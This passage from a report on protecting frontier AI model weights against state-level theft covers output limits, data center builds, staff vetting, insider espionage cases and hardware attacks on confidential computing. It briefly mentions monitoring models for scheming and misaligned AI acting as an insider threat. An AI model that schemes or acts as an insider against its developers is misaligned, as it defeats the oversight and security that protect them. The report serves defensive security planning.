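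But public demand varies, so the limit has to be well above average use. If a service sends 400 gigabytes on an average day and has a daily limit of 600 to allow for busy days, an attacker can take about 200 gigabytes a day and finish stealing the weights in 50 days without disrupting many customers. Compressing the weights sixteenfold would cut that to about three days.

Automated research falls between these cases. Ten thousand AI agents that each produced 100 million tokens a day would generate four terabytes of text. If all of it left the enclave, the limit would have to be so high that an attacker could copy the model in two and a half days. If only one percent left, the copy would take 250 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the flow:

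- Developers can strip out the model's written reasoning and send only its conclusions.
- They can summarize results before sending them.
- Systems that need large amounts of the model's output can move into the enclave.
- The protected model can write high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside then carry out.

Each of these has a drawback. Stripping out the reasoning makes it harder for anyone outside the enclave to monitor the model for scheming. Systems that move inside must run tested and signed code, so they become harder to change. A weaker model may carry out a plan badly, which would waste some of the advantage of the stronger one.

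A defender can also compress the text it sends out, which usually shrinks further than model weights because it is more predictable. Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, used a language model with small add-ons tuned to different topics to compress chat text to about a tenth of the space its tokens normally take, or roughly 0.2 bytes per token. The calculation above assumed four bytes. At 0.2 bytes, 100 billion tokens a day take up 20 gigabytes. A thief limited to that volume would need 500 days instead of 25 to copy the 10-terabyte model, or a month if they compressed the weights sixteenfold.

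This trick requires the computers at both ends to run the same model and get exactly the same numbers. Small differences between chips can garble the text. Decompressing each answer also requires running a language model, which adds to the cost.

The same researchers tested a much narrower channel, in which the strongest model could only answer yes or no. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempted a problem and wrote ten questions about its solution. The much stronger Claude Opus answered them, and Haiku tried again. Only ten bits had to pass between the two. Depending on the test, Haiku then solved 7 to 72 percent of the problems that it had first failed but larger models could solve.

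The result is less impressive than it looks. On a set of grade-school math problems, Haiku recovered 23 percent with Opus's answers and 19 percent when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from checking its work. Opus also had the correct solution when it answered, which it wouldn't have on an unsolved research problem. For now, ten bits from a strong model can't replace its full answer.

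### Training one model at several sites

Developers increasingly want to train a single model at more than one site, because few places can supply enough power and cooling for the largest runs. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links distant data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so they can work on the same model almost in real time. They warn that attackers could intercept the traffic on such links.

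The SL5 Standard probably rules out training one model across several sites. During training, each site calculates changes to the weights, and the sites must combine their changes before they continue. For a 10-terabyte model, a full set of changes can run to several terabytes. Even with a limit of 400 gigabytes a day, one exchange of 10 terabytes would take 25 days, and conventional training needs many exchanges. Raising the limit enough to make this practical would let a thief move data just as fast. The changes are also sensitive, because someone with an old copy of the model could use them to update it.

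The remaining option is to carry disks between the sites. In an example the standard labels speculative, separate sites do reinforcement learning and combine their results once a day by courier. Daily exchanges might suit reinforcement learning better than the initial training on huge amounts of text, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time attempting tasks. But a 100-day run would allow only about 100 exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues say that training across sites may prove infeasible under this rule. They ask for creative solutions and for evidence on whether long-distance links could be made safe.

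If nobody finds a solution, a developer that wants SL5 will have to fit its largest training run into one facility. The largest AI sites are campuses of several buildings, and the rule about hardened conduits for enclave traffic between buildings suggests that a campus may count as one facility. If only a single building counts, the limit on the size of a training run would be far tighter.

Running a finished model at several sites is easier, because a courier can deliver the weights once and each site can then answer queries on its own. But every extra enclave needs its own Red Zone, guards and cleared technicians, and gives a spy service another place to attack. A developer that wanted SL5 for an automated researcher would therefore have good reason to use a few very large sites.

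### What the older standards leave out

A company building an AI data center today has no official standard for defending it against a nation-state. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, with the needs of a data center that a single company owns and uses to train frontier models. It found that the standards work well for the systems they were written for but were not designed for AI training. Guo and Tomlinson reached a similar view for NIST five months later, and IAPS also found no security standard specifically for AI data centers.

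Existing standards don't protect checkpoints well enough, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Checkpoints are copies of a model that developers save during training so that they can resume after a failure. Hardware fails every day, so a long training run leaves many of them in storage. Each one is portable, and a thief could take a version that was 95 percent trained even if the developer guarded the final weights carefully.

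Another gap is that older standards concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data center, where companies also place much of their security equipment. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between chips inside the cluster, too fast for ordinary monitoring tools, so an intruder who is already inside is more likely to go unnoticed. The SL5 Standard therefore restricts what code can run and requires encryption between chips, which needs features that some current chips lack.

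The third gap is in the building. The Foundation for American Innovation found that standards for ordinary data centers rarely call for enough protection against leaked signals. IAPS says that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against eavesdropping, and that outside researchers struggle to test it because the designs are secret.

These analyses agree about the problem, but the field is small and they aren't fully independent. Asher Brass Gershovich cowrote the IAPS report and also works on RAND's framework. The Foundation for American Innovation recommended writing overlays on NIST's catalog a month before the SL5 Standard appeared in that form. The analyses' agreement is better evidence that the standards are missing than that any particular replacement would work.

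The government has started work on a standard. The program for a July workshop at NIST (2026) listed talks on the SL5 Standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI. Guo and Tomlinson's draft came out the same month, with public comment open until late September. It covers only the computing systems, though it mentions that high-security sites can limit the rate of data passing through their gateways. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling equipment, suppliers and staff to a separate effort. The official work is therefore furthest along on computer systems, while companies are already constructing the buildings.

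### How long does a secure site take to build?

An ordinary AI data center can go up quickly. xAI says it took 122 days in 2024 to turn a disused factory in Memphis into the first stage of its Colossus site. The first buildings at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, opened in September 2025, about 15 months after construction began.

Classified sites can take much longer. The NSA broke ground on its Utah Data Center in January 2011 and finished it in 2014. Electrical failures rather than security rules caused part of the delay. But the Utah site was designed for only 65 megawatts, far less than a frontier training site uses today. A developer that began an SL5 site in January 2027 would open it in spring 2028 at Abilene's pace, or in 2030 at Utah's.

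Accreditation adds steps that a commercial builder doesn't normally face. For a government SCIF, officials review the security plan before construction starts and inspect the finished space before anyone may handle secrets there. A company that certified its own site would spend less time waiting for officials, but it would still need to vet construction workers, watch deliveries and test the shielding. If it skipped these steps, it could end up with an eavesdropping device inside its walls.

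The unfinished rules also hold up design. An architect can't order shielding until someone decides how much it must block, or lay out the enclave without knowing whether it needs a separate building. The SL5 Task Force is trying to settle such questions by building test facilities. According to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the standard's authors, the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier AI companies.

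### Could developers upgrade the sites they are building now?

IAPS judges that the AI data centers now under construction are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. It argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. Guo and Tomlinson also favor this approach, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers can't add items with long lead times at short notice. None of these sources estimates the savings, but the reasoning is sound. Shielding an empty hall is an ordinary construction job. Once the hall is full of servers worth billions of dollars, builders have to work around them or shut them down, and every idle month wastes much of the investment.

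A developer could disconnect an existing site from outside networks, install a hardware limit on outgoing data, put encryption devices on its links and build mantraps at the doors without replacing the building. The continuous barrier, the radio shielding and the filtered openings for power and cooling would be harder to add. Shielded racks might reduce the need to rebuild whole rooms, which is one reason the unanswered question of how strong the racks must be is important.

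A paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, offers some grounds for optimism. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* addresses a different problem, a data center that is itself untrusted. It argues that added defenses become vastly cheaper if they are allowed to let a little information through. At five kilobits per second, a fairly small model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years to leak, and the 10-terabyte model would take about 500 years.

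The argument is weaker for encryption keys, because a typical key has only 256 bits and could escape through the same leak in a twentieth of a second. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, but a state may already have one from an intercepted transfer or a discarded disk. An upgraded site could therefore accept modest shielding around most of its machines only if it kept the keys in separate hardware with much stronger protection.

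The requirements depend most on how much of the site has to be inside the enclave. Training needs direct access to the weights, so a site that trains a protected model would have to convert most of its computing space. A site that only runs a finished automated researcher for the company's own staff could convert just one hall. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes further and proposes a site that only runs models, which it argues developers could build with existing technology.

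A company that rents space in someone else's data center, as Anthropic does, also can't easily rebuild the walls, replace the guards or remove the other customers. IAPS adds that limits on energy and permits are pushing many new data centers outside the West, where it expects them to be especially vulnerable. A hostile or compromised host government could control the roads, power supply and local workforce around a site, and better shielding wouldn't prevent that.

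The cheapest step now is to prepare one site so that it can be upgraded to the top level later. A developer could choose a site it owns, with enough distance between the building and the fence, and leave one hall with few openings in its walls and room for shielding and separate power and cooling. Once the standard is finished, the developer could complete the hall without shutting down the rest of the site.

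## Can companies vet and watch their staff well enough?

Even a perfectly shielded data hall needs people to run it. Technicians replace failed chips, engineers sign the code that runs beside the weights, couriers carry encrypted disks between sites, and someone sets the limit on outgoing data. Any of these people can undo part of the protection. RAND rates bribery and planted job candidates among the methods most likely to work for the most capable states.

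A company can check its machines more thoroughly than its people. Thiergart and colleagues describe the vetting scheme in the SL5 Standard as the strongest that private companies could feasibly run. They leave open whether it would be enough, without government help, against a top state.

### How states get people inside

The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, which brings together US agencies and their contractors, wrote that states frequently recruit or compromise insiders to get at corporate and national secrets (INSA 2020). States sometimes pay these insiders. In 2014 and 2015, Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees. One, who managed media partnerships, took a luxury watch and at least $200,000. The other, an engineer, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts. Neither had to hack anything, because their jobs already gave them access. A US jury convicted the partnerships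 manager in 2022, but the engineer had already left for Saudi Arabia.

Other approaches start more gently. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, paid him $3,500, and later asked for technical details of the company's engines. The FBI found out and used the engineer to lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. In 2022, a US court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison.

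States can also threaten a target's family. In a case that went to a New York jury in 2023, people working for China had flown a former official's elderly father to New Jersey to warn his son that the family would suffer if he didn't return to China. They weren't trying to steal technology, but the same threat could work on an engineer with parents in China.

A state can also get its own agent hired. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity and an altered photograph. He had passed four video interviews, and he passed the background check because the identity belonged to a real person. The company noticed when he began loading malware onto his work laptop. A spy who first did the job well for a year or two would have been harder to detect.

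### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented insider case at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired in 2019, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on Google's AI chips and computing systems to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors said in their 2024 indictment that he had pasted text from company files into a notes app on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. They also said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China.

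During this time, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and he later founded his own company. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he applied to a talent program run by the Shanghai city government, saying he wanted to help China build internationally competitive computing power. He copied the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

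In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts and upheld the rest. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had meant to work with the Chinese government. In October the United States imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities linked to a Chinese investor. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

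Ding's case is discouraging because even an unsophisticated thief was able to copy files for almost a year, though it isn't a proven case of a state running an agent inside a developer. A limit on outgoing data wouldn't have stopped him from taking 2,000 pages, which is a small amount of data. A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because the copying began about three years later. His second job and long absences were better warning signs, but an employer learns of these only if it keeps monitoring people after it hires them.

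### Five levels of sensitivity

To vet and watch staff, a company following the SL5 Standard assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels (SenLs), based on the position's access to protected models and critical systems, and reviews these assignments every year. A companion document, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework* (2025), sets the exact boundaries between levels.

| Level | Access | Checks | Duties |
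|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | From ordinary corporate access upward | Private SF-86 form, criminal record checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | More sensitive roles | The same form, closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Highly sensitive roles, but no unescorted entry to a Red Zone | Adds interviews with the employee and references | Accept two-person approval, announce travel |
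| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights, and anyone who enters a Red Zone unescorted | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Follow special custody rules, accept limits after leaving |

The Private SF-86 is modeled on the questionnaire that applicants for US security clearances fill in. The government's version runs to more than 100 pages and covers past addresses and jobs, relatives and contacts abroad, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a federal crime, while someone who lies to an employer usually risks only losing their job.

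Spies would also want the forms. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. A developer that collected similar forms would hold a list of its employees' debts, affairs and foreign relatives, and would have to guard it almost as carefully as the weights.

Everyone repeats the screening at intervals that shrink from 18 months at SenL-1 to 13 months at SenL-5. The difference is small, so the top level depends more on interviews and monitoring than on frequent rechecks. The monitoring also has to cover AI agents. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out that existing insider programs have not yet adapted to them.

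Two-person rules limit what a single bad employee can do. Staff must work in pairs inside a Red Zone, and two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve operations on the weights. Software can enforce the approval rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

The rule is much weaker against a state that recruits two people. Suppose a site has 50 custodians, two of whom work for the same foreign service, and the company assigns a random pair to each of three daily shifts. There are 1,225 possible pairs, so the two agents would work together about once every 400 days. Rotation makes it harder for partners to corrupt each other, but the service could still wait a year or so for its agents to be paired. The agents might also trade shifts to work together sooner.

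### How many people need the top level?

The standard's other rules make this group much larger than the word "custodian" suggests. Every workstation on the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, so a researcher who works there every day needs either SenL-5, the highest level, or a SenL-5 colleague at their side. If 1,000 researchers use the network, the company has to vet almost all of them at SenL-5, hire many escorts, or move most of their work off the network.

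Data center staff add to the number of people the company must screen. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sickness, so keeping two people on site at all times takes ten, not counting those who repair servers. If 20 technicians work unescorted on each shift, the site needs about 100 technicians. With 1,000 researchers and 100 technicians at SenL-5, the company would repeat more than 1,000 screenings a year, in addition to screening new hires.

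A later version of the control, apparently still a draft, may narrow this. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* applies the requirement to people with unescorted access to weight enclaves, which would leave out many researchers on the wider network. It offers two ways to vet those covered: a formal partnership in which the government investigates and decides, or the company-run sensitivity levels. It calls the partnership the stronger option.

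### What a government clearance adds

Federal investigators can consult records that no employer can see. PolicyRisk's summary of the relevant statute lists government, commercial, credit and social media sources, along with watchlists. The government's continuous checks also cover foreign travel and reports of suspicious financial activity. A company can confirm a degree, call references, search court records and, with consent, check someone's credit, but it can't find out whether an applicant's former roommate is a known intelligence officer. INSA argued that rules on sharing such information keep companies from learning about threats among their own staff. It wanted the government to share more while respecting employees' privacy and due process rights.

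But clearances don't stop everyone. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for nine years, passed two lie detector tests in that time. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence, also held a clearance. Clearances make it harder to place an agent, but they are much less of an obstacle to recruiting someone who becomes angry, indebted or frightened years after being cleared.

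A developer also can't simply apply for clearances for its staff. According to a RAND study of federal vetting, a government agency must sponsor each applicant, and the applicant's official duties must require access to classified information. Model weights aren't classified, so a company would need classified contracts or some new legal arrangement. Applicants must also be US citizens, with rare, limited exceptions.

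The wait for a clearance has become less of an obstacle. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), investigations in the high-risk tier, which includes Top Secret, took 82 days in April to June 2026. The whole process took an estimated 146 days, down from 220 the summer before but still above the 75-day target. The 146-day figure seems to leave out the slowest tenth of cases. A preliminary decision, which can let someone start work during the investigation, took 24 days.

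So staff could get clearances within the six months that the SL5 Task Force allows for activation, but with little time to spare. A thousand extra cases would add less than 1 percent to the backlog at the main investigating agency, although that backlog grew by a fifth in the same quarter, to 121,000. Public employers also face waits. The federal cybersecurity agency had roughly 250 recruits awaiting clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Automation may help. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the investigating agency's claim that AI was greatly speeding up its work, though the overall times don't yet show a change on that scale.

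### What the law allows an employer to do

Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring under California and Illinois law as an open question, and several leading developers have their headquarters in California. Each time a California employer pays an outside firm for a report on someone's character or reputation, it must first notify the person in writing and get their written consent. The firm generally can't report convictions more than seven years old unless a regulator explicitly requires the employer to check for them.

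California's privacy law has fully covered employees since 2023. Employees can ask what data the company holds on them, and the company may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Protecting a model from theft by a state is a strong purpose, but a court might still object if the company monitored a cook as closely as a weight custodian. The five levels help because they base how intrusive the checks are on how much access a person has.

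Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, so a company with a data center there would need consent from anyone using its biometric locks. People can sue for $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. Federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors, which intelligence agencies use routinely. The regular integrity tests Aschenbrenner proposes would therefore have to work without lie detectors unless the government ran them.

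Restrictions on staff after they leave are also hard to enforce. California voids nearly all agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A company can still require former custodians to keep its secrets. It could also take departing custodians off sensitive work and keep paying them for six months before their jobs formally end. But they will still know what they learned, and former employees have less to lose by talking than current ones.

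### The foreign researchers

A rule that only US citizens may work near the weights would exclude much of the field. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied the top fifth of AI researchers, judged by their 2022 conference papers. Of those working at US institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Some of those who studied in China are now US citizens, and many of the researchers work at universities, so the figures don't give the share of foreign nationals at AI companies. They do suggest that a developer could lose a large part of its research staff under such a rule.

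Discrimination law would also limit a company that made such a rule on its own. Employers may not treat people differently because of their national origin, and usually may not prefer citizens over refugees or recent permanent residents. People on temporary visas have less protection against citizenship rules. The main exceptions apply when a statute, executive order or government contract requires the restriction, so a developer would have more freedom to restrict staff under a government program than on its own. In either case, it could still ask every employee about foreign contacts and judge each person's answers.

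Those answers are hard to judge when the applicant grew up in China. In 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American investigations firm, and detained five local employees. An American company that wanted to interview an applicant's old neighbors in Chengdu might endanger both the neighbors and its investigator. Often it would know little about the applicant and have to either restrict their access or take the risk. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to give non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices an equivalent check.

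The atomic bomb project shows why nationality is a poor substitute for vetting. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from Germany, and Theodore Hall, a New Yorker, both gave Soviet intelligence details of the bomb's design. Many of the refugees who worked beside them were loyal and hard to replace. Exclusion can also strengthen a rival. In 1950, the US government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile program.

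Foreign ties still matter. A government can pressure an employee far more easily through relatives within its reach than through relatives in the United States, and the employee may be entirely loyal until that happens. Employees with family in China or Russia may themselves be safer without access to the weights, because threatening them would achieve less. A company could offer them research jobs away from the enclave without treating them as suspects, but it would have to be careful that these did not become second-class jobs.

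### What nuclear plants do

In the nuclear power industry, private companies already vet their own staff under public rules. Before an American plant lets someone into its protected areas alone, it must verify their identity and work history, check their credit and criminal record, ask about their character, and arrange a psychological assessment. Staff learn to report worrying behavior by colleagues, and supervisors review each person every year. The plant repeats the credit and criminal checks every five years, or every three for the most sensitive jobs, and runs random drug and alcohol tests.

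A nuclear plant's operator decides who gets in, but it can use government records as well as private sources. Congress requires plants to take fingerprints and lets them receive the FBI's criminal records through the nuclear regulator. Operators also share information, so one plant can learn that another has rejected a worker. Workers don't have to be citizens, but plants must confirm a foreign worker's immigration status.

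AI developers could use much of this, especially access to FBI records and the exchange of information between competitors, but a government would have to set up both. All nuclear companies also follow the same rules, so none loses engineers to a competitor with looser vetting.

Plant vetting mainly addresses a different threat. It aims to keep out people who are unstable, addicted or violent, and a state's agent would take care to be none of these. The closer model for SL5 is the stricter program for people who handle nuclear weapons, which combines a government clearance with yearly medical and security reviews. RAND already calls for a similar program at SL4.

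### Fewer people or deeper checks?

A developer can shrink the group that could betray it or examine a large group more closely. Simple arithmetic favors the first. If each of n people has an independent chance p of working for a foreign service, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 percent, this is about 40 percent for 50 people and nearly 100 percent for 1,000. Vetting that cut p in half would still leave the larger group at 99 percent. Vetting would have to cut p twentyfold, to 0.05 percent, to bring the larger group's risk down to the smaller group's. Nothing in the record of spy cases suggests that background checks are that good.

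The advantage is smaller in practice, because p can rise as the group shrinks. An OC5 operation has about 1,000 people, so it could assign one operative to each of 1,000 employees, or 20 to each of 50, enough to study their debts, friendships and children's schools. This is why RAND's SL5 benchmark includes physical protection for key people. A small group that has to approve everything also becomes a bottleneck, and a few resignations or illnesses could halt work on the model.

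Restricting access slows research, because engineers have to wait for a custodian, learn less about how the model behaves, and can't fix problems themselves at night. Even at $10,000 a person, deeper vetting of 1,000 people would cost $10 million, a tiny fraction of the price of a data center. The larger drawbacks are reduced privacy, legal disputes, and the loss of people who fail or refuse the vetting.

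A sensible way to protect the weights would be to apply the strongest available checks to a few dozen custodians, ideally with government help, and keep everyone else behind hardware limits that no single person can change. A dishonest researcher outside the enclave could then leak some results, but not terabytes of data. This wouldn't work for algorithmic insights, because too many people have to know them. To protect those, a company has to vet widely and accept that some secrets will still get out.

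### Would good people leave?

Braun predicted that SL5's restrictions would frustrate staff, and vetting also intrudes on their private lives. A researcher may not want an employer to know about an old addiction or a brother in Tehran, particularly when that employer decides promotions. Competitors would gladly hire anyone who left. The government's Performance Accountability Council says that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of the vetting.

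Its complaint, though, is mainly about duplicate forms, repeated fingerprinting and months without an answer. A private company could avoid most of that, pay far more than the government does, and offer work on a model that exists nowhere else. National laboratories and aerospace companies have recruited excellent scientists for decades despite requiring security clearances. The comparison is imperfect because an AI researcher who dislikes the rules can usually find similar work without them, and a bomb designer can't.

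How many staff a company loses therefore depends largely on how many people the rules cover and whether other developers adopt them. A company would probably lose few people if it limited the strictest level to a few dozen volunteers, paid them extra and let them return to ordinary work. The risk of losing staff would be much greater if it applied that level to 1,000 researchers while a nearby competitor checked only résumés and references. An outside body could hold the forms containing staff's private information, so that managers saw only whether someone had passed.

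Monitoring can also alienate staff who would have helped with security. In 2020 a Russian man offered a Tesla employee $1 million to plant malware at the company's factory in Nevada. The employee reported the offer, and the FBI arrested the man. Companies need staff to come forward like this, including those who have already made a mistake or received a threat against their family. Staff are more likely to do so if the security team has a record of helping such people keep their jobs.

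## Is the hardware good enough, and can it be changed in time?

Vetting makes a technician less likely to betray a developer, and the hardware determines how much a dishonest technician can take. A stolen disk of encrypted weights is useless without the key. But the weights have to be decrypted while the model runs, because the existing methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a frontier model.

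The weights therefore have to be readable inside the accelerator, the specialized chip that does nearly all of a model's arithmetic. Most accelerators are GPUs, graphics processors adapted for AI. In their study of Nvidia's H100, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) noted that a GPU needs code and data in plaintext (unencrypted) in its own memory at runtime. An attacker who can read that memory doesn't have to break the encryption anywhere else.

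### From the disk to the chip and back

Confidential computing is meant to hide the weights everywhere except inside protected chips. In Nvidia's version, the accelerator depends on the host, the ordinary processor that runs the rest of the server. The table shows the weights' path through such a server.

| Where the data is | What protects it | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Disk encryption | Nothing, unless the thief has the key |
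| The host's memory | A confidential virtual machine, an area that the processor encrypts and closes to the server's other software | Flaws in the processor, and physical attacks on the memory |
| The connection from host to accelerator | Fresh encryption, with keys that the two agree on at startup | Information about the transfers, such as their timing |
| The accelerator's memory and cores | Access controls and sealed packaging | The weights themselves, to anyone who gets past these |
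| Links to other accelerators | Encryption on newer systems | All the traffic on some older systems |
| The way back to the host | Encryption by the accelerator | Whatever the developer then releases |

Before the host sends any weights, it checks the accelerator by attestation. The accelerator produces a report on its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and signs the report with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip at the factory. The host compares the report with Nvidia's list of approved values. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the accelerator releases the session keys only after this check succeeds. A counterfeit accelerator would therefore receive nothing readable.

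The SL5 Standard calls for making the weights readable in fewer places. The developer would encrypt the weights where it prepared them, and only the accelerator would decrypt them. The accelerator would also encrypt its results before the host could access them. The host runs far more software than the accelerator and is easier to hack, so it would handle only data it cannot read.

### What the standard wants and what Nvidia sells

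Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host, taps the wires or attacks the chip itself. The table compares their main requirements with what Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before this year's Rubin, provides. It combines their assessment with Nvidia's own account, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

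| Feature | What it means | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | A fixed part of the chip that holds its secret identity and checks the firmware that loads | Yes |
| Attestation | Signed proof of the chip's identity and firmware | Yes |
| Memory closed to the host | The accelerator alone decides what the host can read | Depends on the host's protections |
| Encrypted links | Encryption of all traffic between accelerators | Yes, for up to eight GPUs |
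| Signed code | The chip runs only firmware and programs with an approved signature | Firmware yes; the rest depends on the host |
| Tamper protection | The chip resists or detects physical attack, and may erase its secrets | Only against basic attacks |

Blackwell's dependence on the host is the largest gap that better design could close. In Nvidia's system, the weights pass through the host's confidential virtual machine, which also has full control over the GPU's configuration. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of that virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines.

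Signatures alone would not solve the problem either, because an attacker who controls the host could run approved operations, each harmless by itself, in an order that leaks data. One of two remedies that Thiergart and colleagues consider promising is to have the accelerator's firmware check that operations arrive in an approved sequence. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does this and also removes the need to trust the host processor. It was designed for accelerators from Huawei, a Chinese company, so American developers can learn from the design but are unlikely to install the hardware.

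The other remedy is to bundle operations into larger programs that the developer has verified as a whole. This needs no help from the chip's maker, but it makes the developer's software more complicated.

Nvidia has improved its protections with each generation. It left out encryption between the chips in eight-GPU systems with the older H100 and H200 to improve performance. Blackwell encrypts those links. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia promises speeds close to those of an unencrypted system.

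Rubin systems can also use Nvidia's own host processor, Vera, so a developer doesn't have to depend on Intel or AMD to protect the host. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* describes Vera's confidential computing features. But the host is still a trusted part of the system, while the SL5 Standard calls for an accelerator that can protect itself without relying on the host.

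Google has published much less about the security of its accelerators, called TPUs. In November 2025 it introduced Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on TPUs in sealed environments and uses attestation. Google built the service mainly to protect users' data, so the service doesn't show that a TPU would withstand a spy with physical access. AMD is better known for confidential computing on its server processors than on its accelerators. It backs UALink, an industry standard for links between accelerators. The standard's 2025 specification provides for encryption, but developers can use it only if the chips they buy include it.

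The choice of chip also affects how many suppliers a developer has to persuade. Google designs its own accelerators and can add a security feature if it is willing to pay. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so it would have to get the same protections from three companies or keep its most sensitive model on one type of chip.

### What researchers broke

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that require physical access to a server. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment for two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000. Those two worked only on servers with an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. The third, TEE.fail, worked on current servers and used equipment that cost less than $1,000, which is the entire budget of the weakest class of attacker that RAND defines.

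TEE.fail extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this made it possible to run AI programs without any protection while they still passed Nvidia's attestation. The attack broke the host processor rather than the GPU itself. Nvidia's attestation relies on that processor, a dependence the standard identifies as a concern.

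Intel and AMD published advisories, but neither plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Both companies exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to stop. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, explains that AMD's design treats the cloud company's software as untrusted, but AMD assumes the company won't attack the running hardware. AMD has responded to some related attacks, and its current firmware checks for one kind of memory manipulation when the server starts and reports the result in the attestation.

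Nvidia's position on physical attacks is less clear. The SL5 Standard says that commercial threat models exclude them, but Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated" ones. They say Nvidia aims to protect against devices that tap a server's memory or connections. Two months after their August 2025 paper, TEE.fail showed that the host processors Nvidia relied on for this protection could not provide it, and the processors' suppliers had not promised to.

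A real fix requires new processors. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt memory, and considers a hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026. Intel sold consumer chips that resisted such attacks but discontinued that protection, partly because it slowed the chips down. Nvidia also left out encryption on its older eight-GPU systems because of performance, so vendors may again choose speed if customers don't insist on security.

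The accelerator's own memory is harder to attack because it sits in the same sealed package as the processor. Nvidia's promises don't cover attackers who open the package, which Gu and colleagues say is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Each chip also holds only part of a large model. But *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that laboratory equipment for analyzing failed chips can read out logic and memory. A state could afford the equipment and a supply of chips to practice on.

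Other research concerns remote attackers. In 2026, two teams independently used memory errors on older Nvidia cards to take control of the whole host machine, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The attack worked only when one protective setting was off, as it was by default. It shows how an intruder who can already run code on a GPU might reach the rest of the server, though it did not break confidential computing.

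Gu and colleagues also looked for leaks in the H100's confidential mode. The chip hid nearly all its internal control data from the host, but the host could still read values from 1,042 fields, and Nvidia has not published what most such fields do. Commands to the GPU were encrypted, but information about their order and status was not, so an attacker might be able to repeat or reorder some commands. The leaks revealed how data moved, not the weights. The researchers couldn't judge how well one important route was protected because Nvidia keeps the software closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

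### How late can a developer ask for a new feature?

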